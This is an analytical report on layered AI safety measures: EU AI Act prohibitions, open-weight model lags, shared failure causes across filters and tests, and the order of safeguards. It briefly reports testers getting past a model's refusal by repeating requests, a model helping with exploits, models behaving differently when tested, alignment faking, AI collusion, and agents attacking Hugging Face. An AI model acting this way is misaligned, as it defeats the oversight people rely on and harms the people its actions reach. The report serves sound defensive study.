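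Some people doubt Anthropic's motives. When the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's later six-week delay is some evidence against this, since six weeks is a significant amount of time to lose when, by Amodei's account, US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that wants to win could also accept a delay that short.

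Not everyone who supports pacing wants AI to progress more slowly than it does now. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a comment from Dean Ball, who signed an earlier open letter on pacing. Ball said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A threshold could fit that aim, since it slows developers only while their safety measures lag behind.

### Prohibitions in contracts and in law

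A company's use policy is part of its contract with customers. The company can write the policy quickly and enforce it immediately by closing an account. But it can also change the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind people who use another developer's model. A legal ban takes years to pass but applies to every company in the market, and a court or regulator can impose penalties that go beyond losing an account.

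Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains the best-known legal bans. It has applied since February 2025 and prohibits AI systems for:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality
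- building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people by their biometrics in public in real time for police purposes, with narrow exceptions

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, adds bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. The National Law Review's July article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the bans apply from 2 December 2026. They affect general-purpose models more directly than most of the older bans do, because an ordinary image generator could produce such material on request. Developers therefore have a legal reason to filter for it.

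A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000.

Fines on this scale give a large company good reason to obey. They would do little to deter someone who wants help with a biological weapon, and Article 5 does not mention weapons. Ordinary criminal law covers that person, but it can be enforced only if somebody discovers the plan. Legal prohibitions and developers' use policies therefore complement each other. The law restrains companies and public bodies that might otherwise build a harmful system openly, while a use policy lets a developer cut off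 an individual without waiting for a prosecutor.

### Objections to prohibited uses

In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, experts gave prohibitions of high-stakes uses fairly low ratings for each risk, and their comments help explain why. Some objected that nobody had defined "high stakes". Advice on a loan, a cancer diagnosis and the control of a power station could all qualify, so a company that had to guess might ban too much or too little.

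Article 5 avoids some of this difficulty by listing practices instead of banning whatever is high-stakes. A list is easier to apply, but people can still dispute what counts as manipulation or significant harm. It also goes out of date. The bans on intimate images and abuse material came more than a year after the original list took effect, by which time the tools for making such images were already in use.

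Experts also doubted that anyone could enforce a prohibition against determined users. Identity checks and monitoring help only where a developer hosts the model, and a ban, however it is worded, will not stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home. But a ban can deter those who would suffer from being penalized. A hospital or an employer is unlikely to risk a fine by using a banned product, and its supplier is unlikely to offer such a product.

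The remaining worry was that prohibitions would sacrifice benefits, particularly in medicine. An error by a tool that helps doctors read scans can kill, but banning the tool could lead to more deaths if it finds tumours that doctors miss. The best response is to ban narrowly and regulate the rest. The EU partly does this. It exempts medical uses from its ban on inferring emotions at work, and it imposes duties on many medical AI systems instead of prohibiting them. Developers of general-purpose AI have a harder task, because the same question about a toxin may come from someone planning a poisoning or from a doctor treating one.

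## Weaknesses that several measures share

Someone who downloads an open-weight model escapes the developer's ban on harmful uses, its identity check and its request filter all at once. This is a common-cause failure, and at least four other causes can also weaken several families of measures together. The table shows how each cause could affect each family.

| Family | Published weights | One company under pressure | One definition of harm | Related models | Misleading tests |
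|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Lost | Hasty vetting | Wrong features restricted | Little effect | Wrong people in each tier |
| Filtering | Lost, except for filtered training data | Looser filters | Same gap in every filter | Same attacks missed | Filters too weak |
| Bug bounties | Repairs never reach old copies | Lower rewards, narrower scope | Gap lies outside the scope | Model that marks reports shares the error | Wrong scope |
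| Safety drills | Nobody can withdraw the model | Postponed | Emergency never rehearsed | Little effect | Wrong emergency rehearsed |
| Risk thresholds | Useful only before publication | Moved or explained away | No threshold for the missing harm | Model that marks tests is too generous | Crossed unnoticed |
| Prohibited uses | Developer cannot enforce them | Lax enforcement | Harm not prohibited | Monitoring misses violations | Little effect |

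Researchers have measured few of these effects, so most of the entries are plausible mechanisms and not findings.

### Published weights

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, publishing a model's weights permanently removes the controls that depend on hosting it. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would also escape those controls.

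A model's trained refusals remain in the published weights, but users can often train them away, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. In a joint British and American test, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting, The Decoder reported.

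The danger depends on how capable the published models are. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had estimated a lag of around three months. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

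The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed like the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The two estimates come from different tests, so the later one does not show that the gap widened. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

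These lags limit how long a closed model's filters and identity checks can keep a capability from misusers, because an open-weight model may offer the same capability without them after perhaps half a year. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, though it may not be enough for everyone. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

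Two kinds of safeguards still work after a model's weights are published. One is filtered training data, which helps at least until someone retrains the model with enough of the missing material. The other is measures outside the model, such as DNA screening, emergency response and criminal law.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can add filters, but someone who intends to misuse the model has no reason to add them. In remarks to TechCrunch carried by iAfrica, Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, said that companies hosting such a model want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

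Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model and run it without sharing confidential data. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The critic Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals, so its success is weak evidence that they could do the same.

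The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open-source models. If so, open-source models, which have the fewest layers of control after release, also lack one of the pre-release checks.

### One company behind every layer

A developer usually sets its own thresholds, builds the filters, vets the users, tests the results and pays for all of this. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes. When a rival is about to release a better model, competition gives the company a reason to shorten the tests, relax a filter that annoys customers and postpone a drill, all at the same time. Competition has already led companies to weaken written commitments, including Anthropic's pledge to pause.

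This pressure can make layers tend to fail at the same time even when they have no parts in common. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks in ordinary months and 20% in rushed ones, half of all months are rushed, and the layers fail independently within any month. Together they let through 0.1% of attacks in an ordinary month and 0.8% in a rushed one, or 0.45% on average. A developer who cubed the average miss rate of 15% would expect only 0.34%.

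In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use "safety tax" for what a company gives up to make a system safe, often performance. Their extreme example is a rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010. The rule would prevent catastrophe, but companies would have to give up so much that many would ignore it. Layers with a low safety tax should therefore survive competition best. Anthropic's newer filter, for example, costs much less than its 2025 predecessor, so the company has less reason to cut it.

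A company also has commercial reasons to keep its layers strong, since a disaster could drive away customers and bring stricter laws. But outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is stronger if the company runs all the tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes them a useful check. However, it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests.

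### One definition of harm

A developer has to define harm before it can filter for it. Using one definition for every measure is convenient, but they then all share any gap in it. Suppose the developer's list of dangerous biology covers human diseases but omits crop diseases. The data filter leaves papers on how to spread crop diseases in the training data, and the request filter is trained to allow questions about them. The use policy does not prohibit the subject, and the bug bounty does not pay for reports about it. An attacker who wants to destroy crops may then get the model's help without a jailbreak.

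Tests based on the same list will not reveal the problem. If one harmful request in 20 concerns a subject missing from the list, and the layers miss all of these and stop 99.9% of the others, the developer will measure a miss rate of 0.1% when the true rate is about 5.1%.

Using the same definition in the policy and the filter lets users learn one set of rules and spares the support team from explaining why the filter blocks something the policy allows. The developer can keep these benefits and still ask specialists who have not seen its list of restricted topics to write the test questions. If they include questions about crop diseases, the tests can show that the list omits them. However, these specialists may have the same training as those who wrote the list and overlook the same things.

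### Products and filters from the same family

Many filters are language models, often smaller ones related to the model they protect. If a chatbot fails to detect that a riddle is really a request for a nerve agent, a filter built on a related model may miss it too.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used two public collections of answers.

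| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 2 percentage points in the Helm collection and 7 in the Hugging Face collection, after adjusting for other characteristics such as accuracy. These increases are small compared with the agreement among models in general, so buying a filter from another company might remove only a little of the overlap. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. If this holds for filters, the overlap could grow as models improve.

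*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Combining models can therefore still help a filter if it blocks whenever any model flags a problem, though this also causes more false alarms. The benefit is much smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Even if every model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have left all 15 wrong on only about 0.003% of questions, compared with the actual 1.6%.

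Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% would have got none. Shared mistakes explain only part of the difference, since some firms picked the same model and some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

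None of these experiments used filters on harmful requests. The multiple-choice results show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, but not how often both err on the same question. A developer needs that second rate to work out how much protection a filter adds beyond the model's own refusals.

Shared errors can also affect tests, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a grader that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

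### Tests that misjudge a model

Pre-release tests guide several decisions, so an error in them pushes all those decisions in the same direction. In the earlier threshold example, the estimate was that the model would add 0.2 successful attacks a year without protective layers. Layers that let through 5% of attacks would cut that to 0.01, which met the limit. If the true figure is 0.8, the same layers leave 0.04, four times the limit, even though each works as designed. The developer may also have offered the model to too many people because of the low estimate.

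Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter tasks, and a patient attacker could use more. But its simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, which probably made them easier to break into than a well-protected company's network.

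If a model behaved well only because its developers were testing it, more tests of the same kind would repeat the misleading result, so the error would be harder to find. Monitoring after release could reveal the difference in behavior, unless the developer had reduced monitoring because the tests went well.

### Whether alignment techniques fail independently

That kind of deception is one of seven conditions that Dung and Mai used to examine alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. They knew of no earlier work devoted to whether such techniques fail together. They chose seven techniques:

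- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
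- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger system.

For each technique, Dung and Mai considered whether each condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure.

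| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not pay the safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early on to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
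| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The table follows their summary and omits three pairings they found unclear, such as whether debate would cost too much. Their discussion is less favourable to some techniques than the summary. For instance, they add that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion.

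They tentatively concluded that many failure modes are shared. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all of them, so a developer who combines these three gets much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Scientist AI and iterated amplification fail under different conditions, but cost more. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because, leaving aside the doubt about debate's cost, at least one of them withstands every condition except the last. But nobody has yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading general-purpose model.

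Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second layer that also misses 10% overall, but misses 80% of the attacks that got past the first, reduces the share that gets past both to 8%. Adding instead a layer that misses 30% of attacks, independently of the first, reduces it to 3%.

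Their analysis is a reasoned judgement based on the literature and does not estimate probabilities, so a condition that gives two techniques a small chance of failing looks the same in the table as one that is certain to defeat both. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these measures work so differently from the techniques in the table. That difference is a reason for developers to combine alignment training with measures outside the model.

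### When another layer increases the risk

Shared weaknesses can make an extra layer useless, and some researchers argue that an extra layer can even make a system more dangerous. Their argument builds on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and pass failures on quickly. Safety devices can add to the complexity because they are extra parts. Vetted access tiers have a version of this problem, since an impostor who gets into one faces weaker filters.

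In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) contrasted this theory of normal accidents with the usual case for redundancy. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also wrote that adding guards is politically appealing because leaders need to be seen to act after a disaster, even when its causes are uncertain.

Sagan identified three ways extra guards could backfire. Each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, which he treated as a common-mode error. Guards may make less effort if they expect colleagues to do the work, a problem known as social shirking. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks.

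Shirking and overcompensation are easy to imagine at an AI company. The team that trains a model to refuse harmful requests may stop early because it expects the filter to catch the rest, while the filter team relies on the refusals. Risk thresholds formally allow a kind of overcompensation, since a developer with stronger measures may release a more dangerous model. If those measures work less well than expected, the public could be worse off than if the developer had lacked them and not released the model.

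Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had warned that more guards could do harm but had not shown that they would. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one of several independent guards succeeds is calculated with the same formula as the chance that at least one of an attacker's repeated attempts succeeds.

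Bunn changed the assumption so that each additional guard multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The results are very different.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found it more plausible to multiply than to subtract, because many experienced operators use large guard forces and presumably don't think six guards are useless. He added that having more guards can make each one more effective. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stay and fight, and a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. One traitor among 20 guards also does less damage than one among five.

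Bunn took the danger seriously. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that American plants had responded to the new rules with longer shifts, hurried hiring and low pay. A developer that adds filters without hiring people to review the flags could exhaust its staff in the same way. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at a real plant or company.

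The available tests of AI filters support adding layers. Anthropic's bounty prototype let through fewer attacks with each additional classifier. But those tests were too short, and covered too little of the company's work, to detect complacency among its staff.

### Measuring joint failures

Bunn's solution was to use mock attacks to study how effectiveness changes with the number of guards. American nuclear sites already hold these exercises, with equipment similar to laser tag. Defenders know when a test is happening, though, so they will probably shirk less than usual. Bunn also wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking.

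A developer can test two filters more directly. It runs the same attacks past each filter separately and records which ones each misses. Testing the filters only in sequence is not enough, because the second would never see the attacks that the first had stopped. If N attacks include a that the first filter misses and b that the second misses, independent filters should both miss about:

N × (a ÷ N) × (b ÷ N) = ab ÷ N

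Suppose the developer tries 900 attacks in plain language and 100 in code.

| Attacks | Number | First filter misses | Second filter misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 40 | 30 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Coded | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 31 | 8 |

Overall, the two filters jointly miss nearly four times as many attacks as they would if they failed independently, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.3 in the beta-factor model. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 13 joint misses. A ratio close to 1 would have suggested independence, and a ratio well below 1 would have shown that each filter tends to catch what the other misses.

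The filters' failures overlap because both filters miss coded attacks much more often than other types. Within each type of attack, they fail almost independently. The developer could therefore gain more by decoding messages before filtering them than by adding a third filter that also tends to miss coded attacks.

Testing whether two good filters share a weakness takes many more attacks. If each filter misses 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both should miss the same attack only about once in 10,000. In a test of 10,000 attacks, ten joint misses would be clear evidence of a shared weakness, but three would not, because independent filters would produce three or more about 8% of the time. Here too, rewordings of one trick should not count as separate attacks.

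The same comparison works for other layers if the developer can observe them separately. The developer could check whether the red team's successful jailbreaks are also the ones monitoring fails to flag, or whether impostors who pass the identity check are unusually good at avoiding bans. Testing every combination of on and off takes eight tests for three layers and 64 for six, so a developer would have to concentrate on the pairs it relies on most.

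Attacks on a hosted model cannot show what would happen after its weights are published. To test that, the developer has to give the red team a copy with no identity check, filter or monitoring, and let the team retrain it to remove the refusals. Any layers that still slow the team down would remain after publication.

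## The order in which measures are put in place

Uuk and colleagues did not ask experts in what order measures should be introduced. The evidence on order comes from the experts' written comments and from the measures themselves, some of which cannot work until others exist.

### What the experts wrote about timing

Some experts preferred to act early and repeatedly, before risks could escalate. The earliest measure in the survey was a risk assessment before training, when a company can only forecast what its model will be able to do. Supporters thought it could guide development decisions. Others doubted that anyone could forecast capabilities well enough, and some suggested basing the forecasts on small models. Another concern was that companies would use the assessment to justify training a dangerous model.

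Assessments before release, when testers have a real model to examine, were more popular. Several experts thought these assessments worked better for concrete risks, such as CBRN weapons, than for diffuse ones, such as damage to democracy. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Frontier Governance Framework, which leaves harmful manipulation mainly to monitoring after release. The best order therefore depends partly on the risk. Tests for weapons risks have to come before release because a single successful weapon could be catastrophic, whereas an influence campaign may only become visible once people are using the model.

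The survey also invited experts to propose measures of their own, and several proposals concerned timing:

- a compulsory lag between training a model and releasing it
- evaluations at several points in the model's life
- no irreversible release of a model's weights before evaluation
- plans for withdrawing a release that goes wrong

Nobody rated these proposals, and each may have come from a single expert.

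A lag is useful only if it gives testers enough time and they use that time. In Anthropic's public filter test, no one had cleared every level after five days, so a five-day lag would have been too short.

The proposal about weights has the strongest rationale, because a developer can at least partly correct most mistakes other than publishing weights too early. An earlier list, which Uuk and colleagues tried out at their workshop, included a stricter version that would let a developer publish weights only if no substantial risks or harms had emerged over a sufficient period of hosted use, though nobody specified how long that period should be.

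Developers need to update their tests as well as repeat them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In one study, models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

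### Which measures depend on others

Some of the order follows from what each measure needs in order to work.

| Measure | What it needs first | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Identity checks | Banned users come back under new names |
| Risk threshold | Tests and a prepared halt | Nobody notices the crossing, or nobody can act on it |
| Staged release | Monitoring | The developer widens access without learning anything |
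| Safety drill | A response plan | Staff have nothing to rehearse |
| Bug bounty | Staff who can repair flaws | The developer collects attacks that still work |
| Outside audit | A limit on acceptable risk and the power to block release | A bad result changes nothing |

Uuk and colleagues' descriptions of the measures include the first four dependencies. Their description of bounties mentions only rewarding people who report flaws, but a report doesn't protect anyone until someone acts on it. The last row comes from a workshop attendee, who thought audits were powerful only if someone had defined acceptable risk and could stop a model that failed an audit.

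These dependencies vary in strength. A ban without identity checks still gives a developer grounds to close an account, but a developer can't run a drill without a plan. Staged release and monitoring depend on each other, because staff need real traffic to adjust their monitoring but shouldn't have much of it until the monitoring works. Starting with a few users solves this problem, since staff can check a small amount of traffic by hand while the automatic system improves.

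The dependencies also determine how soon a developer can release a model. Suppose that after training, a company needs four weeks to test the model, three to adjust its filters, four for outsiders to attack them and two for repairs. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the chain takes 13 weeks:

4 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 13

Setting up identity checks takes ten weeks but can happen alongside the other chain of steps. That chain takes longer, so finishing the checks faster would not bring the release forward. If the company has not written its tests by the end of training, and writing them takes eight weeks, the release slips to week 21. Writing the tests during training would avoid that eight-week delay without weakening any layer.

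A compulsory lag of 13 weeks would not burden the well-prepared company, but it would pressure the unprepared one to skip a step, most likely the outside attack or the repairs, because these come last.

### One model from planning to wide release

A company planning a model that might help novices make weapons has to decide before training starts what to filter out of the training data, because changing its mind later means training the model again. By then it should also have set its thresholds, given someone the authority to order a halt, and had engineers check that the halt works.

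During training, the company tests unfinished versions of the model and protects them from theft. A thief could use the model without any of the later layers, so the company must secure it before release. OpenAI counts signs of misbehaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue a run.

Outsiders can also start work during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, one of the four, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. By contrast, the audits that experts rated highly in 2024 come just before release, when a company has already spent most of the money and wants to launch.

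A company usually gives a finished model to its own staff before any customer. By then, the company needs the full test results, monitoring of the model's behavior and a response plan that staff have rehearsed. The long list of measures that Uuk and colleagues collected from the literature included treating internal use like an outside release, with a risk assessment beforehand. This measure was not among the 27 that experts rated, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that it should have been.

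Identity checks, request and answer filters, and account bans have to work when the first outside users arrive. The company also needs people to review the exchanges that the filters flag. If a filter flags 0.05% of 100,000 exchanges a day, one person spending a minute on each of the 50 flags can review them all in under an hour. At 100 million exchanges a day, the same filter produces 50,000 flags, which take about 830 hours to review. A layer that worked for a small group of users can therefore fail after wide release even if it is just as accurate.

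After wide release, the company keeps the bounty open, reports incidents and retests the model whenever it changes. Under OpenAI's framework, when the company accepts a model's residual risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold, so staff know when to reopen the decision. A new jailbreak or better tools for the model could be such a condition.

If the company wants to publish the weights, it should do so last, after a red team has tested a copy without the hosted layers.

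### Three stages at OpenAI

In its November 2026 account, OpenAI says it relies on different layers at each stage. During research, it mainly isolates the model from the outside world. During internal use, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, it adds protection against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour at a much larger scale.

The emphasis shifts because the source of danger changes. A model in research has no customers, so the main concern is what the model itself might do. In internal use, employees can connect it to the internet, company messages and code, which makes it more useful and more dangerous. IT之家 reports that OpenAI depends more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring at this stage. Most of the six families of measures described earlier become important only when people outside the company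 get access, so a developer that prepared only those six would be poorly protected during the first two stages.

After the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI said it should not rely on sandboxing (running models in isolated environments) alone for protection.

The rule against depending on a single layer also applies within each stage. A sequence of stages can look like defence in depth even if each stage has only one strong layer. For example, if isolation fails during research, customer identity checks introduced six months later won't help.

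Moving a model into internal use loosens its isolation, so the monitoring that replaces that isolation has to work before the move. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documents before continuing frontier reinforcement learning would add a check within the research stage. The company would have to show that the layers for the next part of a run are ready, though for now it also decides what counts as ready.

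### The timetable of the EU code

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice followed to explain how they can meet them. The code came out in July 2025, although IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that it was due in May. Companies were pressing the European Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused at the time.

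| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, after a postponement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, after a postponement |

The third date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the postponed dates come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

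The year between the duties taking effect and enforcement beginning gave developers time to work out with regulators what the rules meant, but it also let companies ignore the rules without being fined. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

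The extra time for older models makes sense where newer ones are more dangerous. It makes less sense for an old open-weight model, since its developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must complete the chapter's risk management process before major decisions, such as a new release in the EU or a significant update. *Transparency, copyright, security*, from the law firm Kennedys, adds that they must also run lighter evaluations at set trigger points and review their whole framework at least every 12 months. A yearly review alone would be too slow for companies that release several models a year, so the checks before each release matter more.

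This timetable resembles the experts' proposals for repeated evaluation, but it sets no fixed delay between training and release. It also covers when a company must assess its risks more fully than which layers it must build first. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers must also keep assessing whether their measures work. The standard can therefore rise without a new law. However, the leading companies largely determine the state of the art, so the standard could stay low if they all neglect the same layer.

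Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI and Anthropic. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that it objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

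### Acting early or waiting for evidence

CSET thinks the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. But it also requires things that few companies have tried. Uuk and colleagues wanted much better evidence on how measures affect incident rates, what they cost and what they achieve. Some of their experts feared that compulsory assessments would be done just for show, or would favour large companies that can afford compliance staff.

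The argument for acting early is that the harm is hard to reverse. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model and that it is hard to stop capabilities from spreading. A regulator who waits for proof of danger may not act until after a disaster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to establish agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but the argument for acting early does not depend on its motives.

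A simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. Suppose a compulsory measure costs €10 million a year and has a 20% chance of working, in which case it prevents €30 million of harm a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of €4 million:

0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4

Suppose a year of use reveals whether the measure works, and lawmakers keep it only if it does. There is then a 20% chance of gaining €20 million in each later year, an average of €4 million a year, so the trial pays for itself by the end of the second year. If lawmakers keep the measure even when it fails, the expected loss is €4 million every year.

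Waiting to require a measure would avoid the first year's loss, but it produces evidence only if somebody uses the measure voluntarily. Companies have tested filters on their own because they need filters that don't annoy customers. They have less reason to invite audits that could delay a launch or to report incidents that embarrass them. Early rules are therefore easiest to justify when they require audits and incident reports, which also produce the evidence lawmakers need to judge the other measures. A law that requires a particular kind of filter is harder to justify early, because a better one may exist before the law takes effect.

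## Risks that the combined measures leave uncovered

Even a well-timed set of measures works much better against some risks than others. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 84% of respondents agreed that filtering requests and answers would work against CBRN risks, but only 51% agreed that it would work against damage to democratic processes.

### Which measures suit which risks

The experts' comments show where they expected each measure to help most. In this table, "stronger" and "weaker" compare a measure's expected effect on one risk with its effect on the others, so a measure marked "weaker" for a risk can still be worthwhile.

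| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC checks | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Staged release | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Filtering of training data | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger, with doubts | Stronger |
| Filtering of requests and answers | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
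| Bug bounties | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Safety drills | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Risk thresholds | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Prohibited uses | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |

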